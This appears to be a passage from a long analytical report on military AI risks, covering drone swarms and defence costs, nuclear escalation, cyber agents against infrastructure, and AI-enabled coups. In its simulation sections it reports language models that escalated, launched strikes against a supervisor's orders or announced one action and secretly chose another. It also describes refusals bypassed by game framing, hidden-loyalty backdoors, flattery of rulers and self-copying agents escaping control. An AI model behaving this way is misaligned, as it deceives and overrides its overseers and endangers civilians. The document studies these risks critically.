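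The publicised total has also not quite doubled in almost nine years. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute records a Chinese swarm of 117 fixed-wing drones in June 2017. Any great progress has probably been in the drones' autonomy, which is difficult to show on television. DroneXL (2026) adds that the university controlled all the equipment in its test. It therefore did not have to get different companies' drones to work together, which is the problem the American contest is meant to solve.

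CETC, the state company whose subsidiary supplied the police platform in Xinjiang, has a similar system. Its engineers said on state television that one person can control 96 drones, which complete their mission together "even with zero signal". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) says related claims from Chinese civilian companies make the engineers' claim somewhat more credible. "Zero signal" could mean that the drones lose only the link to their operator, in which case they can still coordinate, but nobody can approve a target or call them back. It could also mean that they lose contact with one another as well, and then they can hardly coordinate unless they can track each other with cameras.

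None of these accounts gives the number of swarms the Chinese military has ordered. China's advantage in manufacturing is better documented. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, said at the hearing that Chinese companies hold more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, and that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

### Other countries

Russia and Ukraine learn about drone warfare mostly from combat. General Marks told the senators that Russia had built a new command structure, the Rubicon unit, to hunt high-value targets with drones. Russia has also tested self-targeting drones in attacks, as in Zaporizhzhia. Metz called Ukraine's small drones the best in the world, and the Pentagon picked two Ukrainian companies for the first phase of its own programme.

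Israel has had an autonomous weapon, the radar-hunting Harpy, since the 1980s. Turkey matters partly as an exporter. STM's Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, and Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* mentions that Baykar sells its much larger Akinci to customers in Africa and the Middle East. North Korea's state news agency said in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI, but this is weak evidence of what the drones can do.

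### What limits a large swarm

**Communication and coordination.** Linking every drone in a swarm of *n* directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 19,900 for 200 drones and almost two million for 2,000. Engineers can avoid this by linking each drone only to its neighbours. With six neighbours each, 200 drones need 600 links. But information must then pass from neighbour to neighbour, and a jammer that blocks communication in one part of the swarm can leave the rest acting on old data.

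The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that armed forces would probably need further advances in AI or networking before they could deploy swarms. Klare, a critic of military AI, worries that drones following simple rules could together adopt tactics that nobody programmed. He imagines such a swarm attacking civilian infrastructure or a nuclear communications site. His more extreme suggestion, that swarms might attack their own side, has little support. But the basic problem is real, because testing each drone separately would not show how a thousand behave together.

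**Energy and range.** In the first Drone Dominance contest, 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. Officials said that in the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. This is a clear improvement, but the figures aren't quite comparable, because the second covers only models entered for long flights and gives no failure rate for individual drones. Range is also expensive. The Air Force expects its planned strike drone to fly about 4,000 miles and to cost around $10 million, excluding sensors and weapons. Cheap drones can attack a distant city only if somebody first carries them close to it.

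According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, each launch vehicle in CETC's system carries 48 drones, a command vehicle manages up to 96, and a support vehicle handles logistics and maintenance. A full set of 96 drones therefore needs four vehicles, two of them launch vehicles. If each vehicle has a crew of three, which is a guess, 12 people operate the 96 drones, or eight drones per person.

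Launching 200,000 drones at once with this equipment would take about 8,300 vehicles and 25,000 people. Reloading the vehicles and firing again would cut the number needed, but it would lengthen the attack and give people time to hide. Simpler launchers, such as boxes with few or no crew, would reduce the number of people needed much further. A large attack would still involve far more people than one soldier at a screen, and many of them could refuse to take part or warn somebody.

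Marks visited a special forces unit that used six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and he wanted to cut the number to one or two. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that only one company in the American market makes drone motors. She had heard in Ukraine that manufacturers were revising their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon holds its contests every six months. At the Ukrainian pace, many of the drones in a stockpile of 200,000 might be useless against an up-to-date enemy within a year.

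### How the defences work

Jamming is usually the first defence. One jammer can affect many drones at once, but it does little against drones that need neither a radio link nor satellite navigation. Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range, and stray rounds are dangerous in a city. Interceptor drones ram the attacking drone or explode near it. Metz said many of the new defences around the world use small drones this way, so some factories that supply attackers can also supply defenders.

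A laser can burn through a drone or blind its camera, but it has to hold its beam on one target at a time, and fog or rain weakens the beam. A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or destroys the electronics of everything in its beam, which makes it promising against a dense group of drones, but only at fairly short range. Nets, walls and cellars can be the most useful protection for civilians.

The Pentagon's deliveries to Central Command suggest that most of the defences now arriving are simple. The $782 million bought attack drones and vessels as well as 24,000 counter-drone systems, so the counter-drone systems must have cost less than about $32,600 each on average. A laser or a missile battery costs far more.

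### The cost of a shot and the cost of a drone

Shephard Media reports that Swarm Defense Technologies will build 4,000 one-way attack drones, with munitions, under a recent American order worth at least $25 million, or about $6,250 per drone. That is much less than the $30,000 to $40,000 that West said the military had been paying for a small drone, but over 12 times the $500 he said adversaries pay.

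The defender's cost is

cost per drone stopped = price of a shot ÷ chance that the shot works

The table applies this to an attack with all 4,000 drones. Only the $6,250 price comes from a contract, and the interceptor row assumes an interceptor costs as much as the drone it chases. The missile price is a round figure for a large air-defence missile such as the Patriot. The other prices and all the success rates are illustrative assumptions.

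| Defence | Price of a shot | Chance it works | Cost per drone stopped | Cost of stopping 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | $17.8 billion |
| Interceptor drone | $6,250 | 50% | $12,500 | $50 million |
| Burst from a gun | $500 | 20% | $2,500 | $10 million |
| Laser | $10 | 50% | $20 | $80,000 |

The attacker spends $25 million. Missiles would be ruinously expensive for the defender and interceptor drones cost twice as much as the attack, but guns and lasers cost less than it. Defence therefore does not always cost more than attack, contrary to a common claim.

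However, the price of a laser shot doesn't include the price of the laser itself. If a laser can reach two kilometres and the drones fly at 100 kilometres an hour, each drone is in range for 72 seconds. If the laser needs an average of 12 seconds to destroy a drone and aim at the next, it can destroy six before the rest get past. To stop 4,000 drones arriving together, the defender would need about 670 lasers in the right place. At an assumed price of $10 million each, they would cost $6.7 billion. A handful of lasers might be enough against drones that arrive in small groups over several days. An attacker therefore gains a great deal from being able to launch all its drones at once, which makes the limits on launch and coordination very important.

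The comparison also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Marks complained that an enemy can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship, which puts the United States "on the losing end". But if the drone had even a 1% chance of destroying the ship, the expected loss would be $20 million, and a $4 million missile would be well worth firing. The ship's main problem is that it may run out of missiles before the enemy runs out of drones.

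### Where attackers have the advantage

Senator Jack Reed told the hearing that drones now cause more than half of all battlefield casualties in Ukraine, even though soldiers there have jammers, guns and nets. Attackers clearly have the advantage over an individual soldier in the open, but both armies have drones, and neither has turned this advantage into a quick victory. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, by contrast, Azerbaijan used drones to destroy more than 1,000 pieces of Armenian equipment in about 43 days, as Senator Mike Rounds recalled from a book on the war. How much drones achieve seems to depend heavily on whether the other side has drones and defences of its own.

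A capital far from the border is safer from drones, because small ones can't reach it unless someone smuggles them close, and bigger ones cost more and give more warning. Some will still get through, as Iranian drones did when they caused American casualties in 2026. But a defence against small drones is worth having even if it misses some. If one person dies on average for every two drones that arrive, as Aguirre assumed, 4,000 drones would kill 2,000 people in an undefended city. A defence that stopped 90% of them would reduce the deaths to 200, and an attacker who wanted to kill 100,000 people would need two million drones instead of 200,000. If a defence stopped 90% of 20 nuclear warheads, the two that got through could still destroy the city.

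Such defences cover few people. In September 2026 the Pentagon signed counter-drone contracts worth up to $4.15 billion to protect priority American defence sites, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). The world's richest military is starting with its own bases, and protecting every town similarly would cost far more.

Against **an undefended population**, the cost of shooting down a drone is irrelevant because nobody is shooting back. The attacker's main obstacles are range, launch capacity and walls, and walls protect people much less in a siege than in a short raid. Obsolescence also largely stops being a problem, because stockpiled drones that the enemy's latest jammers had made useless at the front would still work against people who have no jammers.

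## How military AI could lead to nuclear war or the failure of essential services

Military AI could destroy a nation indirectly, by helping to cause a nuclear war or by shutting down the electricity and water that its population depends on. Destroying a nation directly, with drones that kill people one by one, would be slow and expensive.

### Would wars become easier to start?

A government that sends soldiers to war usually loses support at home when they die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines prevents much of this loss of support. A strong country could then attack a weak one with less opposition from its own public, and two strong countries might be more willing to start small clashes that grow into a larger war. More capable machines would increase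 these dangers because an attacker would have to risk fewer soldiers. A country that can't hurt the invading army might also turn to terrorism or assassination.

Even if machines save lives in each war, more wars could cancel out the gain. If machines cut the deaths in an average war by a quarter but wars became a third more frequent, total deaths would be the same as before.

The sceptical reader who had disputed Aguirre's account of drone attacks also doubted this argument. The reader wrote that governments go to war mainly over national interests, and that history doesn't show that precise weapons make people much more willing to fight. Aguirre replied that the low risk to the attacker matters more than precision, and pointed to American drone strikes. Those strikes are good evidence about small uses of force but poor evidence about invasions.

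They also involved human pilots. Aguirre concedes that under a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, piloted drones would still give the United States most of the same advantages, except in the rare cases where an enemy can block the signal. Such blocking is common in Ukraine, so autonomy offers a greater advantage than he expected. But the threshold for war falls mainly because soldiers are absent from the battlefield, and remote control already achieves much of that.

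The argument also assumes that machines spare soldiers, but the heavy losses to drones in Ukraine suggest that an attacker can save many of its own soldiers only when the other side has few drones.

### When machines fight machines

Commanders want to know in advance how an autonomous weapon will behave, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can exploit it. Aguirre therefore expects militaries to make these weapons less predictable, as well as faster. Two forces armed with them could start a fight that neither government ordered and that nobody could stop in time.

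A patrol drone could mistake jamming for an attack and fire. If the two sides then traded replies every two seconds, and each reply doubled the number of drones involved, about 1,000 drones would be fighting after 20 seconds. The doubling is hypothetical, but officers would struggle to understand what had happened in 20 seconds, let alone stop it.

So far, though, only machines have been destroyed. Leaders would probably still have to order the next step, such as bombing an air base, and they may find it easier to accept the loss of drones than the deaths of sailors. The sceptical reader therefore argued that incidents would be less likely to escalate. Both sides could be right, because the danger is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If autonomous weapons tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance of escalation, the danger would rise by half.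 Nobody has good measurements of either quantity.

### A small change in the chance of nuclear war

Aguirre thinks this danger easily outweighs the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. His argument rests on a short calculation:

extra expected deaths = deaths in a nuclear war × its probability × relative rise in that probability

He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people in its first year, and that its probability over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 140 million.

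About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars that involved states, so the sceptical reader estimated that a 25% reduction in these deaths would save roughly 650,000 lives over 30 years. That is slightly more than Aguirre's lowest estimate of the deaths that military AI would cause, but far less than his highest. The table shows how large a relative rise in the probability of nuclear war would cancel out the lives saved.

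| Deaths in a nuclear war | Probability over 30 years | Rise that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 285 million | 0.5% | 46% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 13% |
| 600 million | 5% | 2.2% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 0.16% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 0.05% |

The two lowest death tolls come from American war plans of the early Cold War that Maas and colleagues describe. The 1962 plan would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on such plans, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including deaths from fallout in neutral and allied countries.

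Reaching a billion deaths probably requires a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that even 100 bombs could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, but scientists still dispute the models, and not everyone at risk would die. Aguirre's upper figure of seven billion was about nine-tenths of humanity when he wrote, so it is a worst case.

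The weakest input is the 10% rise, which Aguirre assumes rather than derives. If autonomous weapons instead made incidents less likely to escalate, the same calculation would overwhelmingly favour building them. The calculation therefore shows that their effect on nuclear war matters far more than the number of soldiers they might save, which the sceptical reader came to accept, but not whether that effect is good or bad.

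### Six ways AI could affect nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues distinguish six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely.

| Where AI comes in | How nuclear use could follow |
|---|---|
| Launch decisions | Software that authorises a launch or selects the targets acts on a false alarm |
| Pressure on leaders | Faster fighting, or mere fear of the enemy's AI, leaves less time to check a warning |
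| Supporting systems | A fault spreads from a power grid or an intelligence computer to the forces that rely on it |
| Information | Distorted or faked reports mislead leaders, and a third country may have planted them |
| Cyberattacks | An attack on nuclear command systems, or on ordinary equipment they share, looks like the start of a nuclear strike |
| Strategic balance | Better tracking of submarines makes a first strike look feasible, or makes the other side fear one |

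Giving AI the launch decision is the most alarming of these and probably the least likely. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on in a crisis, the system would launch the arsenal if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. The process was almost automatic but still involved a few human operators. Some American commentators want a modern equivalent, but senior defence officials have ruled it out, and Maas and colleagues saw little interest elsewhere.

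A government might still want such a system to make its nuclear threats more credible. Payne, whose simulations appear below, cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automation may have had this effect because people had less control over carrying out the threats. Being unable to back down may help a leader frighten an adversary, but it is dangerous if there is a false alarm.

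The other five are more plausible because they don't require a government to hand any nuclear decision to AI. A warning system, for example, could mislead a president who still makes the decision. Nobody has recordings of a real large-scale nuclear attack, so engineers have to train such a system on simulations and guesses. Adding automatic safety features may not solve the problem. Maas and colleagues warn that these features can make a system harder to understand and its operators too trusting.

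### What the nuclear powers have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

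Their August 2026 count includes both the United States and China, which suggests that neither has publicly withdrawn the promise. But it doesn't show how committed Biden's successor is to that promise. The 2024 statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it doesn't provide for inspections.

The promise also covers only the decision itself. A president would still keep it if they ordered a strike after reading an AI system's summary of the evidence and choosing from a list of options that AI helped to write. The protection it gives therefore depends partly on how AI systems behave as advisers.

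### Language models in simulated crises

In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put large language models in charge of imaginary countries that could negotiate, trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated early on, though peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and nuclear use was rare. The same review describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

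In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in which three models led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also programmed occasional accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

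The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones are meant for strikes on the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
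| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games, but all-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The samples are also small, since each model's percentages are based on about 14 appearances.

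Payne's results may not apply to real governments, because nobody dies if a model loses, no general can refuse its order, and every game ended with a winner. The rules may have rewarded aggression, since Claude won all its open-ended games against the other two models by escalating steadily. The setting also affects whether models take part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. However, a military planner could present a real decision as a game, perhaps without meaning to get around a refusal.

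That experiment gave only one side nuclear weapons and ruled out retaliation, so launching guaranteed victory. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although a sound adviser's answer should not depend on the language used.

Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to avoid the incentives of a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises where nuclear use was an option, every model chose it less than 2% of the time, but they threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

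This is much less nuclear use than Payne found, partly because Payne's games gave the models repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn adds up to about 27% over a game. That is still well below Payne's 64%, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the pressure of an opponent or the aim of winning.

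The answers in Jensen and colleagues' test were also inconsistent. The five identical runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, but policy can't explain why identical runs disagreed. Because of this inconsistency, an official who wanted a more aggressive recommendation could ask again and might get one.

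No human experts answered the same questions, so the test doesn't show whether the models are more dangerous than people. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, although it included no nuclear options. Together the experiments are good evidence that language models are unreliable advisers in a crisis, but weak evidence about how often a government that used them would go to war.

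### Cyber weapons against power and water

An attacker could also do great harm to a nation without using nuclear weapons. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. They expect the main targets to be electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives a state power over its enemies. Hospitals depend on all three. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government, as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons.

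An AI agent that escapes control can copy itself, so it may be harder to stop than a drone, which eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. If the agent spread to machines around the world, defenders could never be certain that they had removed every copy. Even the government that released it might be unable to end the attack after making peace.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, no state was publicly known to have used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They argued that AI tools could already perform almost every stage of an attack separately, and that attackers mainly lacked software that could reliably coordinate the tools and decide what to do at the end. Amodei has since written that AI-led cyberattacks have happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. Spying is easier to repeat safely than sabotage, but both begin by breaking into a network.

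Dubber and Lazar argue that such an agent could be robust enough for the real world because computer networks follow precise rules and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. They point out that two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. Defenders might not notice a large AI model copying itself, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without anyone noticing in time. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model scattered across many machines would run slowly, which seems the best reason to think that this danger is still some way off.

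It is harder to see how such an attack would kill millions. Bostrom and Ćirković's financial threshold for a global catastrophe, $10 trillion, is about 700 times the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. Amodei also thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

The death toll would depend heavily on how long the failure lasted. In a country of 50 million people where 1% of the population dies each year, a failure of power and water that doubled the death rate would cause roughly 42,000 extra deaths a month and take two years to cause a million. A total loss of clean water could be far deadlier, but engineers would be working to restore it. An agent that kept disabling repaired systems would therefore be much more dangerous than one that caused a single blackout. Dubber and Lazar recommend separate networks for different services, manual controls and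 paper records, which would also help against ordinary hackers.

### Would nuclear weapons deter conquest by drones?

Amodei takes seriously the objection that a country could deter conquest by drones by threatening to use nuclear weapons, but he doubts this would work against an enemy with AI far beyond today's. Such AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so.

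Naval specialists generally regard submarines as the nuclear forces most likely to survive a first strike because they are hard to find. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so searchers depend mainly on sound. Specialists disagree about how long submarines will stay hard to find as sensors and underwater drones improve. Maas and colleagues think cheaper naval drones could make them easier to track.

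The difficulty of finding submarines depends mostly on how far away a sensor can detect one. If a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Europe, and each sensor could detect it within ten kilometres, covering it all would take at least 32,000 sensors. If the range were one kilometre, it would take 3.2 million. Doubling the range cuts the number of sensors by three-quarters, so AI that picked out a submarine's faint noise from the background could help greatly. An enemy could also try to follow each submarine from its port, but the submarine's own navy would look for the pursuer.

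The attacker then has to find all the submarines at about the same time. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each of four submarines, it would find all four only 66% of the time. A single survivor could destroy many cities. Britain is more exposed, because it has no other nuclear forces and normally keeps just one armed submarine at sea. Disabling the warning satellites wouldn't prevent retaliation, since a surviving submarine can launch its missiles after the bombs have landed, and it might provoke the launch that the attacker hoped to prevent.

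Even if its submarines remained hidden, a government that shared Amodei's fear that an enemy could find them might use its weapons early in a crisis, before losing them. Maas and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, that leaders act on what they think the enemy can do.

Amodei's other replies don't depend on such advanced technology. An attacker might bet that no government would start a nuclear war over drones, particularly if the drones seized territory gradually and killed few people. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to hope that an ally would risk nuclear war for them.

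He also suggests that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment to retaliate. It is uncertain whether AI could do this, but if it could, nuclear weapons would be little help, as they were to the Soviet Union, which had thousands of them when it broke up in 1991.

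## Whether AI could let a few people subdue a nation

In August 1991, four months before the Soviet Union broke up, hardliners in its government sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take power. They needed the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Some writers fear that AI will free rulers from the risk of such refusals. Their argument has four steps:

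1. Rulers can't subdue a nation alone. They need soldiers, police, clerks and informers to carry out their orders.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly, leak the plan or change sides, so rulers have to avoid orders that too many of them would reject.
3. AI systems, and the machines they control, could do these people's work and would obey.
4. Rulers would then no longer need human cooperation, and this limit on what they can do to a population would disappear.

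In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. Autocrats with sufficiently good AI, he argues, would not face that limit.

The argument's claims about AI are a forecast. History supports its claims about human cooperation, though it shows a weaker restraint on rulers than the argument suggests.

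### When soldiers change sides

Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared all known major campaigns of violent and nonviolent resistance between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. One of their explanations is that soldiers and officials are more likely to abandon a government when its opponents are unarmed. An armed rebellion gives the government an excuse to hit back and usually involves far fewer people. Chenoweth adds in Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017) that defections by the security forces greatly raise a nonviolent campaign's chances.

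Some of the link between desertion and the fall of governments may be reverse causation, because soldiers also desert governments that they can see are about to fall. It would be surprising if all of it were, since a government has few options left when its troops refuse to disperse protesters.

Soldiers who can refuse orders, however, may not use that power for the people's benefit. In 2011 Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from mass protests. In July 2013 it seized power from his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, an event Neu (2018) recalls in discussing how defections can end in military rule.

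Rulers also have older ways to keep their forces loyal, such as splitting them into several specialised organisations that can watch one another. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which the likelihood of defection in an average country fell from 76% when the forces were barely divided to 14% when they were moderately divided. But Neu found that an army is more likely to defect when a dictator has made it worse at its job, which dividing the forces and promoting people for loyalty can do. AI would therefore help most when a ruler's army is united and unreliable, and less when the ruler has already made defection unlikely.

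Refusal has also failed to prevent the worst crimes. The economist Bryan Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments killed more than 100 million civilians in total. These governments found enough people to carry out the killings without AI.

### Caplan on why tyrannies soften

Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is an important source for the fear of permanent tyranny. But he traces the weakness of these regimes to their leaders and says little about soldiers who refuse orders.

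Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and that their rule was very secure while millions starved. Only military defeat removed Hitler. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened later, under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan therefore thinks the main danger to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party and becomes leader, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1985.

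Senior officials became sceptics largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be conquered. It could fully avoid both problems only if no free countries remained.

Caplan argues that better surveillance would make dissent easier to find but would not make a regime last longer. In his account, the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras would not reveal what a loyal-looking Politburo member thought. He worries more about brain scans, genetic screening of party members, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

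AI fits this account in a way Caplan did not discuss. Replacing officials with software would leave fewer people who could lose faith in the regime after seeing life abroad, and fewer potential reformers like Gorbachev in its senior ranks. But somebody would still have to inherit control of the software, and the heir could change its instructions. AI might secure the obedience of everyone below the leader without solving the problem of succession.

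Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't shrink and rises to 25% if it drops to one. He offers these figures as judgements to argue with. *Stable totalitarianism*, a more recent overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more weight than Caplan does to AI and autonomous weapons as a route to such a state, but still rates it as less likely than some other catastrophes. Both estimates concern the whole world, so little can be inferred from them about a single country, which a tyrant could hold for a lifetime under much easier conditions.

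### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of a sudden takeover. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup, and that established democracies would be vulnerable too. Davidson also discusses this threat in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

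In the most straightforward case, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. In a human army, an order passes through many officers, who may have sworn to defend a constitution. If machines obey whoever is at the top, he can order them to surround the parliament without any officer's agreement. This arrangement may be visible in advance, because someone has to decide whose orders the machines will follow, and a parliament that asks early enough could object to that decision.

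Hidden loyalties would be harder to prevent. The people who train an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves, so that military robots pass their security tests, serve normally and then carry out a coup. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a language model can retain a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue even after standard safety training. Building a robot army that waits for a signal would be much more ambitious, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on testing alone.

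A hidden loyalty also needs few conspirators, which makes it much easier to keep secret. Suppose that everyone who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot with ten members would stay secret about 90% of the time, one with 100 members about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 members almost never.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the best AI. Senior people in a company or government could keep a system to themselves and use its skill in weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup became feasible. A short lead might be enough if the system were fast. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do about 830,000 years of human work in a month, but they would still have to wait for factories to build whatever they designed.

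A reader who commented on the report on the forum LessWrong raised a serious problem for the plotters, who would have to trust the AI to take power on their behalf and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it seized. This might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death. It also makes the prospect worse for the population, since a failed plot might leave the AI in charge.

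The argument also depends on AI obeying orders. Language models' refusals in the nuclear experiments were easy to get around, but an AI system could in principle resist orders more firmly than any soldier, if the people who trained it wanted that and nobody could retrain it. But in a coup from the top, the plotters may be the people who can retrain it.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei's argument is about "powerful AI", his term for systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which can work on their own for weeks and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer. He names four tools it could give a ruler.

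Amodei imagines millions or billions of autonomous armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. Following every citizen would be very expensive with present drones. If a small drone flew for 30 minutes and then charged for 90, a ruler would need four per person, or 200 million for a country of 50 million. That is 40 times the number of drones that consumers worldwide bought in 2020, and at a guessed price of $500 each, they would cost $100 billion. Most citizens already buy and carry phones that can be used to track them.

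Surveillance is the tool with the most evidence behind it, because China has used a cruder version in Xinjiang. Amodei expects powerful AI to break into almost any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. These silent dissenters would be the hardest to identify correctly, but a ruler might tolerate the errors, as the authorities in Xinjiang did.

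For propaganda, he imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. He thinks this could in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some people have developed delusions while using chatbots, or treat them as girlfriends. These cases show that AI can strongly affect some users, but not that a government could steer most of a population towards an ideology it chose. A government that could do so would have much less need for the drones.

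The fourth tool is an AI strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. It would plan how to use the other tools. A dictator might benefit from such an adviser more than most leaders would because, according to Caplan's history, subordinates in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. But a dictator might ignore accurate warnings, as Stalin did when he had overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The AI could also easily flatter him as his subordinates do, since Amodei lists flattery of users among the faults that AI models have shown.

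### Who might misuse them

Amodei ranks the possible culprits, starting with the one that worries him most.

| Who | Why he worries | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | It combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state | China is behind the United States in AI |
| Democracies with advanced AI | A few operators could get around safeguards against using the army and spies at home | Laws, courts and norms, some of them weakening |
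| Other non-democratic countries with large data centres | They could seize the centres and run the AI inside | Most can't develop the best AI themselves |
| AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and up to hundreds of millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei leaves out terrorists and other small groups because he thinks that seizing power and causing destruction are different problems. A group needs a weapon that is hard to defend against to cause destruction, but it has to overcome everybody else to seize power. The strongest actors are therefore the most likely to succeed in seizing it.

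He rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own people, but he thinks democracies need autonomous weapons and strategic AI to defend themselves. He notes that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

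These two positions are in tension. An army that replaces soldiers with machines to deter China also removes soldiers who could refuse an illegal order at home. Amodei acknowledges this and compares armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. Democracies could ease the tension by requiring many people to approve the use of the machines, but those approvals would slow the machines down, and speed is one of the main reasons to build them.

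### How many people a ruler would still need

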